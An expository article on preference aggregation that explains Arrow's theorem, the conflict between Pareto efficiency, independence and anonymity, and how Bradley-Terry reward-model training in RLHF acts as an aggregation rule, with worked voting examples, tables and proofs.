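# Pareto efficiency, independence and anonymity in preference aggregation: which can hold together, how this is tested, and what it means for reward models

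## Rankings, aggregation rules and reward models

Preference aggregation turns several people's preferences into one collective ranking, as when a committee ranks job applicants or an electorate ranks candidates. Social choice theory, a field shared by economics, philosophy and mathematics, studies the procedures for doing this. The Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda defended rival voting methods in France in the 1780s, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave the field its modern form around 1950. The same task now arises in training language models, where developers collect many people's judgments of a model's answers, fit a single score to them, and then train the model to produce answers that score well.

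### Voters, orderings and rules

An alternative is one of the things to rank, such as a candidate, a policy or a language model's response to a prompt. A voter is a source of preferences, usually a person such as a citizen or a paid annotator who compares responses, though the mathematics does not require voters to be people. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats written principles as voters, with responses ranked by how helpful they are under one principle and by how little harm they do under another. The idea comes from Constitutional AI, a training method in which a written list of principles guides the comparison of responses.

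An ordering is a ranking that is complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for any two alternatives, it places one above the other or ties them. It is transitive if, whenever a ranks at least as high as b and b at least as high as c, a ranks at least as high as c. An ordering without ties is strict. A profile is a list with one ranking for each voter. Three alternatives have six strict orderings, so three voters can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles of strict orderings. With ties there are 13 orderings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives 2,197 profiles. The domain is the set of individual rankings that a procedure must be able to handle, and it is unrestricted if voters may hold any ranking.

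An aggregation rule, which economists call a social welfare function, is a function that assigns one collective ordering to every profile the domain allows. It can be written as a table with one row for each profile and the collective ordering in the last column, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents simple voting rules. Two procedures that produce the same table are the same rule, even if their instructions differ. For three voters and three alternatives, with strict orderings throughout, there are 6 to the power 216 possible rules, or roughly 10 to the power 168.

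Choosing among so many rules requires criteria, which the literature calls axioms. The word is a little misleading, since Arrow considered his own axioms value judgments and never claimed that they were self-evident. Three axioms matter here. Pareto efficiency requires the collective ordering to rank a above b whenever every voter does. Independence requires the collective order of a and b to depend only on how each voter orders a and b. Anonymity requires the collective ordering to stay the same when voters exchange their rankings.

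### Three voters and a cycle

Suppose three voters rank three responses to the same prompt. Voter 1 ranks them abc (a best, c worst), voter 2 bca, and voter 3 cab. The obvious procedure is to decide each pair of responses by majority vote.

| Pair | Voter 1 (abc) | Voter 2 (bca) | Voter 3 (cab) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a | b | a | a, by 2 to 1 |
| b and c | b | b | c | b, by 2 to 1 |
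| a and c | a | c | c | c, by 2 to 1 |

The majorities rank a above b, b above c, and c above a. This is a cycle, so no ordering agrees with all three majorities. Every voter has a consistent ranking, but no response is best by majority vote, because each of the three loses to another.

Condorcet published the paradox in 1785. Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), used it to open the argument that led to his theorem, with disarmament, cold war and hot war as the three alternatives. He noted that deliberative bodies do decide by a series of pairwise votes, and he saw the pattern in then-recent proposals before Congress for federal aid to schools. In such a series, the order of the votes determines the result. If the three voters above first compare a with b and then compare the winner with c, they choose c. Starting with b and c leads them to a, and starting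 with a and c leads them to b.

Only 12 of the 216 profiles of strict orderings produce a cycle. If voter 3 switches from cab to acb, for example, the cycle disappears and the majority ordering is abc. If all profiles are equally likely, the share with cycles grows with the number of voters and of alternatives, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. A rule with an unrestricted domain must still return an ordering on every profile, including those 12.

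### How a reward model is trained

A reward model is a program, in practice a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually train one as a stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator reads a prompt x and two responses and marks the better one. The dataset stores the prompt, the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻ as a triple. When annotators rank several responses, developers often split the ranking into pairs. The labels may also come from AI feedback or from automatic checks of whether a task succeeded (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

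The next step needs an assumption about how preferences relate to scores, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. In the form given by *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), every item has a positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one item to another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. An item with twice the strength of its rival therefore wins two comparisons in three. The score r is the logarithm of the strength, which makes the chance of preferring one response to another a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Training looks for the scores under which the recorded labels are most probable. This is the same as minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss, summed over all triples in the dataset:

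L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))))

A term is close to zero when the preferred response scores far above the rejected one. When the rejected response scores higher, the term grows almost in proportion to the gap. Each term depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

The three voters prefer a to b by 2 to 1. If the dataset contained only that pair, the loss would be lowest when the model predicted the same split, which happens when a scores log 2, or about 0.69, above b. The voters also prefer b to c and c to a by 2 to 1, so by the same reasoning b should score 0.69 above c, and c should score 0.69 above a. No three scores can meet all three conditions, because the differences around a loop always sum to zero. With all nine labels in the dataset and a score for each response that can vary freely, the loss is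 lowest when the three scores are equal. The fitted model then predicts an even split on every pair, although the voters split 2 to 1 on each.

So the fit has turned a profile whose majorities form a cycle into an ordering, a three-way tie. It could not have returned the cycle, because numbers are completely and transitively ordered, and any set of scores therefore orders the responses. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that several groups have proposed replacing the Bradley-Terry model for this reason. Training turns the preferences of several voters into one ordering, which is all an aggregation rule does. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) makes the same point about learned systems in general, that the loss function acts as an aggregation rule whether or not the designers acknowledge it. In the idealized case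 where the data give the true share of annotators on either side of every pair and each response's score can vary independently, the fit ranks the responses by Borda count, which scores an alternative by adding up how many others each voter places below it.

Developers do not usually describe their work in these terms. On the common statistical reading, annotators are interchangeable observers of one underlying quality, and their disagreements are errors that average out. Halpern and colleagues grant that this has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. The three-voter example cannot refute this reading, because if a, b and c were equally good and every label were a coin flip, the majorities on the three pairs would form a cycle one time in four. But if 3,000 voters were split into three equal camps with the rankings abc, bca and cab, the two-thirds majorities would not be due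 to chance, and no scores would reproduce them. The camps want different things, and whoever picked the loss function has already decided how to settle the conflict. *Differential Voting* (2026) calls the choice of loss "a normative design decision". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the aggregation rule depends on which comparisons the developers sample and on the model they assume for the labels.

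### One rule's failure and joint satisfiability

Axioms are jointly satisfiable on a given domain if at least one aggregation rule on that domain meets them all. Whether a particular rule meets them is a separate question that requires different evidence. A single profile can show that a rule violates Pareto efficiency, but showing a violation of independence or anonymity takes two profiles, because these axioms compare the rule's results across profiles. Proving that axioms are not jointly satisfiable requires excluding every possible rule, and there are about 10 to the power 168 of them in the smallest interesting case.

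Pairwise majority voting places a above b when everyone does, compares one pair at a time, and counts all voters equally. But it returns no ordering on the cyclic profiles, so on the unrestricted domain it is not an aggregation rule in the sense used here. This leaves open whether another procedure could keep all three properties and always return an ordering. The Borda count always returns an ordering, but it violates independence.

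Condorcet, Borda and their successors studied the properties of particular voting procedures. Arrow instead started from properties and asked which procedures have them. His theorem implies that no rule satisfies Pareto efficiency, independence and anonymity together when there are three or more alternatives and the domain is unrestricted. The domain matters because a rule that fails on certain preference profiles may work without fault on a domain that excludes them.

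This distinction affects what a developer can fix. Suppose someone proves that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can score b above a even though every voter prefers a. The problem is then the training method, and another loss, another type of model or better data may fix it. If the axioms the developer wants cannot all hold together, no such fix exists, and the developer can only choose which axioms to weaken.

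### Where the analogy with voting is loose

An election has a fixed list of candidates, and in the textbook case every voter ranks all of them. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) compare this setting with reward model training and find differences at nearly every point.

The alternatives here are a language model's possible responses, which are unlimited in number, and annotators see only a small sample of them. The reward model must still score any response, including those that nobody has compared with anything. In an election, this would mean rating anyone who might ever stand, as well as the people on the ballot. The free scores in the worked example above are an idealization, because a real network computes all its scores from shared parameters, so a label about one response also shifts the scores of others. Dai and Fleisig argue that an axiom for this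 setting must distinguish what holds for the alternatives and voters seen in training from what holds for all of them. Some requirements do not carry over at all. For example, the requirement that an alternative win if a majority ranks it first has no clear meaning when the aim is to score responses rather than pick a winner.

The comparisons are also incomplete. Each annotator labels only a few pairs, with no guarantee about who labels which, and the annotators may not represent the population whose preferences are at stake. Suppose each of the three voters in the running example labels one pair, so that together they cover all three pairs. There are six ways to assign the pairs, and the labels depend on the assignment even though the voters' preferences stay the same. In three of the assignments the labels form a cycle, and one of those cycles runs in the opposite direction to the majorities.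 In each of the other three, the labels match the complete ranking of a single voter. For example, if voter 1 labels a and c, voter 2 labels b and c, and voter 3 labels a and b, the labels are a over c, b over c and a over b. A model fitted to them orders the responses as voter 1 does, although voter 1 supplied only one of the labels.

Finally, a reward model's scores are an intermediate product, unlike an election result. Developers use them to train a language model, and users see only that model's responses. Halpern and colleagues warn that good properties of the scores need not carry over to the trained model's behavior. Depending on how strongly training favors high scores, even a small difference between two responses' scores can shift a large share of the probability from one response to the other.

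## What each of the three axioms requires

An aggregation rule f takes a profile P and returns a collective ordering f(P). Pareto efficiency restricts f(P) for each profile separately, while independence and anonymity restrict how f(P) can differ between profiles.

### Pareto efficiency

Arrow's theorem uses the weak form of Pareto efficiency, which requires f(P) to place a strictly above b if every voter in P strictly prefers a to b. The strong form requires the same ranking whenever at least one voter prefers a to b and no voter prefers b to a.

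The weak and strong forms are equivalent when all rankings are strict, but they can differ when ties are allowed. For example, a rule that copies voter 1's ordering, including ties, is weakly Pareto efficient, because any preference that everyone shares is also voter 1's. But if voter 1 ties a and b while everyone else prefers a, the rule returns a tie and violates the strong form. Terminology varies, and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) uses "unanimity" for the weak condition and reserves "Pareto efficiency" for the strong one, applying both to the single output a system selects.

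Weak Pareto efficiency places no constraint on the collective ranking when voters don't unanimously prefer one alternative to another in any pair. With three voters and strict rankings of three alternatives, this happens in 102 of the 216 possible profiles, including all 12 that produce a majority cycle. If rankings were random, ten voters would all agree on a given pair in about one in 500 profiles. Real annotators agree far more often because some responses are plainly bad.

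Dai and Fleisig restate the condition for reward models, assuming that each voter has an underlying score for any text. If every voter in the population scores a above b by more than a margin ε, the reward model must do so too, whether or not the training data included those responses or voters.

Few people object to Pareto efficiency. Arrow called it "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) treats it as obvious that a ranking built from human feedback should agree with unanimous preferences. It is also a weak condition. Bachmann and colleagues point out that an outcome can be Pareto efficient even if it is ideal for one stakeholder and terrible for everyone else.

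The best-known objection to Pareto efficiency comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who showed in 1970 that it can conflict with personal rights. His example has two men, one prudish and one lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Suppose each man's preference settles whether he reads the book. Then "nobody reads it" ranks above "the prude reads it", and "the lewd man reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it, so Pareto efficiency requires ranking "the prude reads it" above "the lewd man reads it", which completes a cycle.

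Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, adapts the story to two annotators and three statements about a political party. The adaptation fails because, under the rankings it gives, the ordering "second, third, first" respects both annotators' rights and their one unanimous preference. Sen's theorem does not depend on that example, but its importance for alignment depends on whether some outputs belong to one person's private sphere. When annotators only judge which of two answers explains photosynthesis better, it is hard to see whose rights a unanimous verdict could violate.

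### Independence

Let P and Q be two profiles over the same alternatives. Independence requires that if every voter orders a and b in P exactly as in Q, ties included, then f(P) and f(Q) order a and b the same way. For example, the profile bac, cab, bca differs from the cyclic profile abc, bca, cab in every voter's ranking, but in both, voter 1 prefers a to c and the other two prefer c to a. A rule that satisfies independence must therefore order a and c the same way in both profiles.

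Independence is a strong restriction. Three voters with strict rankings of three alternatives can split over a pair in eight ways, and each split occurs in 27 of the 216 profiles. Independence requires the rule to rank the pair the same way in all 27. A rule that never returns ties is therefore determined by 24 choices, eight for each of the three pairs. That leaves at most 2 to the power 24, or about 17 million, candidates, compared with 6 to the power 216 without independence, and most of those remaining return a cycle on some profile.

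Five voters are enough to show how the Borda count, with one point for each alternative ranked below, violates independence.

| Profile | Three voters | Two voters | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | abc | bca | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Q | abc | bac | 8 | 7 | 0 |

Two voters move c from second place in profile P to last place in profile Q. Every voter ranks a and b in the same order in both profiles, three one way and two the other. Yet the Borda count ranks b above a in P and a above b in Q.

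### Deletion and Luce's condition

Two other conditions are also often called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and one of them concerns the deletion of an alternative. Arrow contributed to the confusion by motivating his axiom with the example of a candidate who dies after the polls close. He argued that preferences about the dead candidate should not affect the choice among the survivors. But a death shortens the list of candidates and leaves everyone's preferences unchanged, whereas Arrow's axiom keeps the list fixed and varies the preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had mistaken one condition for another, and Bordes and Tideman disagreed in 1991.

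The two conditions are related, though. Suppose a procedure recounts after each deletion, using only the voters' rankings of the remaining alternatives. If deleting other alternatives never changes the order of a and b, that order is the one the procedure would return for a and b alone, so Arrow's condition holds. The reverse does not hold. A procedure that copies voter 1 when there are three alternatives and takes a majority vote when there are two satisfies Arrow's condition on each list separately, but deleting c can reverse a and b. The Borda count violates both conditions. For example, deleting c from profile P leaves a with 3 points and b with 2, so a overtakes b.

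The other condition, from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing a and b to stay the same whatever other alternatives are available. A model with this property assigns each alternative a strength, and the probability of choosing an alternative is its strength divided by the total strength of all those available. With two alternatives, this is the Bradley-Terry model. In that model, the odds of preferring a to b are exp(r(a) − r(b)), so they don't depend on any third response. The odds also multiply along a chain, so if a is preferred to b at 2 to 1 and b to c at 3 to 1, the model must predict that a is preferred to c at 6 to 1.

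Luce's condition can misdescribe people's choices when some alternatives are near copies. If annotators are evenly split between responses a and b, adding a light paraphrase of a should leave b with about half the choices, but under Luce's condition b drops to a third. Researchers can test whether annotators' choices satisfy the condition, and whether trained models do.

A reward model can satisfy Luce's condition and still violate Arrow's. Suppose the five voters in the table label all three pairs and a developer fits the Bradley-Terry model with an unconstrained score for each response. On P, b ends up about 0.31 above a, so the model predicts that b beats a 58 percent of the time, although only two of the five voters prefer b. On Q, c loses every comparison and its score falls without limit, while a ends up about 0.41 above b. Both fitted models satisfy Luce's condition exactly, but the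 order of a and b reverses between them even though the labels on that pair are identical. This happens because the fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as the Borda count, a result that Hollender and Kraiczy trace to papers from 2009 and 2024. The Bradley-Terry model's assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained ranking has Arrow's property.

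### Spoilers and strength of preference

The main practical argument for independence is that it rules out spoilers. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, illustrates this with three Republican candidates. 40 percent of voters rank Trump first, then Kasich, then Rubio; 35 percent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio; and 25 percent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. If only first places count, Trump wins, although 60 percent prefer Kasich to him. If the Rubio supporters had ranked Rubio last, with Kasich still ahead of Trump, Kasich would have won with 60 percent. Every voter ranks Trump and Kasich in the same order in both cases, so a rule that satisfies independence cannot reverse their order.

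Independence also removes one opportunity for strategic voting. If Q gives the voters' honest rankings, the two voters who prefer b can report bca instead of bac, which turns Q into P and makes b the winner. Borda reportedly answered this objection by saying that his method was meant for honest people. The political scientist Iain McLean, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that without independence "you have gross manipulability".

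Arrow later defended independence with a weaker argument, that society can observe preferences only among the alternatives actually available. Gerry Mackie replied with the example of the 2000 US presidential election. Independence reasonably prevents the ranking of Gore and Bush from depending on what voters think of Abraham Lincoln. But it also excludes what they think of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and whose support was as observable as anyone's.

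The main objection to independence is that it discards evidence about how strongly people feel. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, calls the axiom "unjustifiably stringent" for this reason. In profile P, two voters place c between b and a, which suggests that they see a wide gap between b and a. In Q they rank a directly below b, which suggests a narrower gap. Maskin shows that this inference holds on average if each voter's utilities for the three alternatives come from a symmetric distribution. For example, if the utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the expected gap between b and a is 1/2 when c lies between them and 1/4 when it does not. The spoiler argument does not justify ignoring this evidence, because nobody ranks c first in either profile, so c takes no first-place votes from a or b. Maskin therefore proposes a weaker axiom that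 still excludes spoilers.

The strength of the evidence depends on where the alternatives come from. Maskin justifies the symmetry by supposing that people choose the voting rule before they know who the candidates will be. But the responses in a preference dataset are whatever a language model generated, and many may be near copies. Five paraphrases of c ranked between b and a would increase b's lead over a in a Borda count without adding information about how strongly the voter prefers b. So the objection is stronger for elections with a few distinct candidates than for reward models, where it is a defect if the ranking of two responses changes with which others were sampled.

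Judgments of fairness can also require information that independence excludes. Mark Fleurbaey gives the example of Ann and Bob, who divide apples and oranges. An allocation is envy-free if neither prefers the other's basket, which means that neither would rather have the allocation with the baskets swapped. A rule that favors envy-free allocations must therefore depend on preferences about the swapped allocation, even when that allocation is not one of the two being compared.

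### Anonymity and neutrality

Anonymity requires f(Q) = f(P) whenever Q contains the same rankings as P, assigned to different voters. The outcome can therefore depend only on how many voters hold each ranking. For three voters and strict rankings of three alternatives, this reduces the 216 profiles to 56 distinct cases.

Arrow's theorem uses a weaker condition than anonymity, which is that no voter is a dictator. A dictator is a voter whose strict preferences are shared by the collective ordering on every profile. On the unrestricted domain, a rule with a dictator cannot be anonymous. Suppose the dictator prefers a to b and everyone else prefers b to a, so the rule ranks a above b. If the dictator swaps rankings with another voter, the dictator now prefers b to a, and the rule must rank b above a. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same after the swap.

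This argument depends on the domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical committee of three in which one member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest to him. Under majority vote he is always on the winning side, which makes him a dictator in Arrow's sense, even though he only follows others and all three votes count equally.

A rule can have no dictator and still not be anonymous. Suppose three voters use a Borda count in which voter 1's points count double. On the cyclic profile abc, bca, cab, the scores are 5 for a, 4 for b and 3 for c, so the result is abc, voter 1's own ranking. If voters 1 and 2 exchange rankings, the result becomes bca, so the rule is not anonymous. But voter 1 is not a dictator, because if voter 1 reports abc and the other two report bca, b beats a by 6 points to 4. Mishra makes a related point that if two annotators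 held all the power in training, the process would satisfy the no-dictator condition and still be undemocratic.

Neutrality is the corresponding condition for alternatives. If the alternatives are renamed in every voter's ranking, the collective ranking must change only by the same renaming. Copying voter 1's ranking is neutral but not anonymous, while a Borda count that breaks ties alphabetically is anonymous but not neutral. Together the two conditions force a three-way tie on the cyclic profile. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a produces the same three rankings, held by different voters, so the collective ranking must be unchanged by the renaming, which is true only of a complete tie.

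Independence does not imply neutrality, so an independent rule can take account of things other than preferences. Suppose a policy takes money from Peter, who is rich, and gives it to Paul, who is poor. Paul favors the policy and Peter opposes it. Now suppose instead that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, but the policy still takes money from Peter and gives it to Paul. Their preferences are the same as before, so a rule that is both neutral and independent must rank the transfer against the status quo the same way in both cases. A rule that is independent but not neutral can approve the first transfer and reject the second. Likewise, a developer who wants to require a larger majority before a risky medical answer can outrank a cautious one must give up neutrality.

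### Whether annotators should count equally

The argument for anonymity is that no person's preference should count for more because of who that person is. For Mishra, respecting democratic norms in training means treating all users and annotators the same.

The argument against anonymity is clearest when the question has a correct answer. Suppose an expert is right 90 percent of the time and each of five laypeople 60 percent of the time, with independent errors and no prior reason to favor either answer. If all five laypeople disagree with the expert, the odds are still about 1.2 to 1 that the expert is right. Under anonymity, a rule can side with the expert here only if it would also side with a layperson who disagreed with everyone else. The argument is weaker where people disagree about values, because there is no accuracy to reward.

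Bachmann and colleagues raise a different problem with anonymity. An AI system may affect some stakeholders much more than others, and these people may deserve more consideration. They therefore call it "*prima facie* unclear" whether anonymity is a meaningful requirement for such systems. They also note that a system can satisfy anonymity by ignoring everybody. They would prefer an axiom that guarantees every stakeholder some real influence, and they propose participation as a first step. Participation requires that people never get an outcome they like less because they stated their preferences.

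Standard reward model training is anonymous only in the narrow sense that the pooled loss does not record who supplied each label. A person who supplies twice as many labels still gets twice the weight. If voter 1 labels every pair twice and the others label every pair once, the fit reproduces the ranking of the weighted Borda count above. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) calls this procedure "anonymous RLHF". It derives that when each source's share of the labels is the same on every query, the trained model's effect on choices is an average of the effects of training on each source alone, weighted by those shares. So a developer who wants people to count equally has to equalize or reweight their contributions.

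Anonymity among annotators guarantees equality only among the annotators, who may be an unrepresentative group of contractors, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes. Correcting for this might require giving more weight to annotators from underrepresented groups, which anonymity forbids. Dai and Fleisig conclude that which axioms are desirable depends on the context of the decision. When the voters are written principles, fairness doesn't require treating them equally. A developer may well want a principle against causing harm to outweigh one about being helpful, which an anonymous rule doesn't allow.

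## Which combinations of the axioms can hold together

With three or more alternatives and an unrestricted domain, an aggregation rule can satisfy any two of the three axioms, but no rule satisfies all three. The table lists at least one rule for each pair of axioms. The last column gives the number of such rules in the smallest interesting case, which has three voters, three alternatives, and no ties in the voters' rankings or the result.

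| Axioms | Rules that satisfy them | Number of rules in the smallest case |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency and anonymity | Borda count, Kemeny's rule | more than 10^15 |
| Independence and anonymity | a fixed ranking, a permanent tie between all alternatives | 90 |
| Pareto efficiency and independence | copying one chosen voter, and nothing else | 3 |
| All three | none | 0 |

Independence accounts for most of the difference between the rows. In 20 of the 56 cases that an anonymous rule can tell apart, the voters are not unanimous on any pair, so a Pareto-efficient rule can return any of the six orderings. The choices in those 20 cases alone allow 6^20, or about 3.7 × 10^15, different rules.

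### Two axioms at a time

The Borda count adds up points without regard to who awarded them, so it is anonymous. If every voter ranks a above b, each gives a at least one more point than b, so a finishes ahead. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, extend this to scoring rules, which award points by position. A scoring rule is Pareto efficient if each position earns more points than the one below it. They describe the Eurovision Song Contest as giving points only to each country's ten favorite songs. If every country ranked one song eleventh and another twelfth, the two would tie at zero, so the contest's method is not Pareto efficient.

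Kemeny's rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, returns the strict ordering that disagrees least with the voters. An ordering's total disagreement is the number of pairs that each voter ranks the other way, added up over all voters. In the earlier profile P, three voters hold abc and two hold bca. The ordering abc has a total of 4, because each bca voter disagrees with it on two pairs. The next lowest total is 5, for bac, so Kemeny's rule returns abc and puts a first, whereas the Borda count puts b first. Whenever the majority preferences form an ordering, Kemeny's rule returns it, because that ordering has the fewest disagreements on every pair.

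Kemeny's rule is anonymous because the total disagreement does not depend on who holds which ranking. It is also Pareto efficient. If everyone ranks a above b, an ordering with b above a cannot win, because swapping the two lowers the total. After the swap, every voter agrees with the ordering on that pair. The swap also reverses the order of c relative to both a and b, for any alternative c that stood between them, but this never increases the disagreement. A voter who ranks c between a and b disagreed with the ordering on both pairs, c with a and c with b, and now agrees on both. A voter who ranks c above or below both a and b disagrees on exactly one of these pairs, before and after the swap.

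Kemeny's rule violates independence. On the cyclic profile abc, bca, cab, those three orderings tie, each with a total of 4 pairwise disagreements with the voters. Breaking the tie alphabetically keeps the rule anonymous and Pareto efficient, though not neutral, and selects abc, which ranks a above c. On the profile bac, cab, bca, each voter orders a and c as before, but the majority preferences now form the ordering bca, so the rule ranks c above a.

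A rule that returns the same ordering on every profile satisfies independence and anonymity, because nothing the voters do can change the result. A rule that ties everything also satisfies both. Neither rule is Pareto efficient. Arrow connected the fixed ranking with a tradition in political philosophy. He wrote that to assume the social ranking never changes with people's values is to assume an objective social good that exists independently of what anyone desires. People had used this view to justify government by an elite, although he did not think it had to lead there. A developer who ranks responses by a rulebook and disregards the annotators uses a fixed ranking.

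A rule that copies the ranking of one voter, chosen in advance, is Pareto efficient, as shown earlier. It also satisfies independence, because the order of a and b depends only on how that voter orders them. Showing that no other rule satisfies both axioms requires a proof.

### Two alternatives and May's theorem

The conflict arises only with three or more alternatives. With only a and b, a profile contains only each voter's ordering of the two, so every rule satisfies independence, and the result cannot be a cycle. Majority rule then satisfies all three axioms.

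Majority rule is one of four rules that satisfy the axioms when three voters choose between a and b with no ties. Pareto efficiency determines the winner when the voters are unanimous. Under anonymity, only two other cases remain, a 2 to 1 vote for a and a 2 to 1 vote for b. The majority can win in both cases, the minority can win in both, a can win in both, or b can win in both.

May (1952) identified two conditions that distinguish majority rule from the other rules in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. Neutrality removes the two rules that favor a or b. Positive responsiveness removes rule by the minority. It requires that if a is tied with b or ahead of it, and one voter then changes in a's favor while the others don't change, a wins.

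May's model, as described in *Kenneth O. May* (Hansen, 2009), also allows for indifference. A vote is 1 for one alternative, −1 for the other and 0 for indifference, and the group decision is a function from the list of votes to 1, 0 or −1. Simple majority decision returns 1 if there are more votes of 1 than of −1, −1 if there are fewer, and 0 if the numbers are equal. May's theorem is that a function defined on every list of votes satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness if and only if it is simple majority decision.

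The proof starts from anonymity, which makes the decision depend only on the number of votes of each kind. If a and b have equally many votes, swapping them leaves those numbers unchanged, so neutrality requires a tie. If a has one more vote than b, changing one of a's votes to indifference gives a tie, so by positive responsiveness a must win when that vote is restored. Repeating this step shows that a also wins by any larger margin, and by neutrality b wins whenever it has more votes than a.

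None of the three conditions (anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness) follows from the other two. A rule that counts one voter's vote twice violates only anonymity. A rule that lets b win unless a has a two-thirds majority violates only neutrality, and a rule that declares a tie unless everyone agrees violates only positive responsiveness.

If a rule for three alternatives satisfies independence and meets May's conditions on every pair, it must decide each pair by majority. On the profile abc, bca, cab, a majority then prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. This is Condorcet's cycle, so the rule gives no ordering.

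Pareto efficiency can replace positive responsiveness in this argument. As shown earlier, anonymity and neutrality force a three-way tie on the cyclic profile. If the three voters instead hold abc, bac and acb, each still ranks a against b, and b against c, as in the cyclic profile. Independence therefore requires the rule to tie a with b and b with c, and transitivity then requires it to tie a with c. But all three voters prefer a to c, so this tie violates Pareto efficiency.

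### Why all three axioms fail together

Neutrality is a strong extra assumption, and the conflict arises without it. The following proof works for any finite number of voters greater than one, whether or not voters may rank alternatives as tied. Let f be a rule for at least three alternatives that is defined on the unrestricted domain and satisfies Pareto efficiency and independence. A group of voters is decisive for a over b if f ranks a above b whenever all its members prefer a to b. The group is weakly decisive for a over b if f ranks a above b whenever all its members prefer a to b and everyone outside the group prefers b to a.

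A group that is weakly decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair. Let G be weakly decisive for a over b, let c be a third alternative, and take any profile P in which the members of G prefer a to c. Let P′ be a profile in which the members of G rank a first, then b, then c, while everyone else places b above both a and c and orders a and c as in P. Because the domain is unrestricted, f must return an ordering on P′.

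| Result on P′ | Reason |
|---|---|
| a above b | G is weakly decisive, and everyone else prefers b to a |
| b above c | Pareto efficiency, since everyone prefers b to c |
| a above c | transitivity |

Every voter orders a and c the same way in P as in P′, so by independence f also ranks a above c in P. Since P was an arbitrary profile in which G prefers a to c, G is decisive for a over c.

A mirror-image argument replaces the winner of the pair. Let the members of G rank c above a and a above b, and let everyone else rank a below both b and c. Pareto efficiency puts c above a and weak decisiveness puts a above b, so G is decisive for c over b. Repeating these two replacements extends G's decisiveness to every pair. For example, it extends from a over b to a over c, then to b over c, and then to b over a. The argument requires at least three alternatives.

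The next step shows that a decisive group of two or more voters always contains a smaller one. Split the group into two parts, neither of them empty, and consider this profile, with any further alternatives at the bottom of everyone's ranking:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| One part of the group | xyz |
| The other part | zxy |
| Everyone outside the group | yzx |

This is Condorcet's cycle with blocks of voters in place of single voters, and f must again produce a ranking for it because the domain is unrestricted. The whole group prefers x to y, so f ranks x above y. If f also ranks x above z, it agrees with only the xyz voters on that pair. By independence, it must rank x above z whenever the voters divide this way over the two, so the xyz voters are weakly decisive for x over z. If f does not rank x above z, then z ranks at least as high as x and, by transitivity, above y. Only the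 zxy voters prefer z to y, so by independence they are weakly decisive for z over y. In both cases, one part of the group is weakly decisive for some pair, and therefore decisive for every pair.

Pareto efficiency makes the group of all voters decisive. Splitting this group repeatedly produces smaller and smaller decisive groups until, if there are finitely many voters, a single decisive voter i remains.

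The proof first uses anonymity here. Voter i is a dictator, so anonymity would make every other voter decisive too. This is impossible on the unrestricted domain, where two voters can disagree, so no rule satisfies all three axioms.

The definition of a rule used here requires the result to be an ordering, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a separate condition, Social Ordering. The proof needs this condition. Under pairwise majority voting among three voters, any two voters are decisive for every pair of alternatives, but neither is decisive alone. On the profile xyz, zxy, yzx, the majorities form a cycle, and without transitivity we cannot infer that either of the two voters is decisive. The proof also needs a finite number of voters, because with infinitely many, the splitting of decisive groups into smaller ones may never end.

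### Arrow's theorem

The part of the proof up to the point where voter i appears proves Arrow's theorem. With at least three alternatives, finitely many voters and an unrestricted domain, every rule that satisfies Pareto efficiency and independence has a dictator. The impossibility for anonymous rules is weaker because it assumes that the rule treats all voters equally, whereas Arrow assumed only that nobody is a dictator.

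The difference matters when a developer gives up strict equality, for example by counting experts' labels double. This scheme is not anonymous, so the weaker result does not apply, but Arrow's theorem does. Under Pareto efficiency and independence, one voter has to decide everything, so no intermediate distribution of power is possible.

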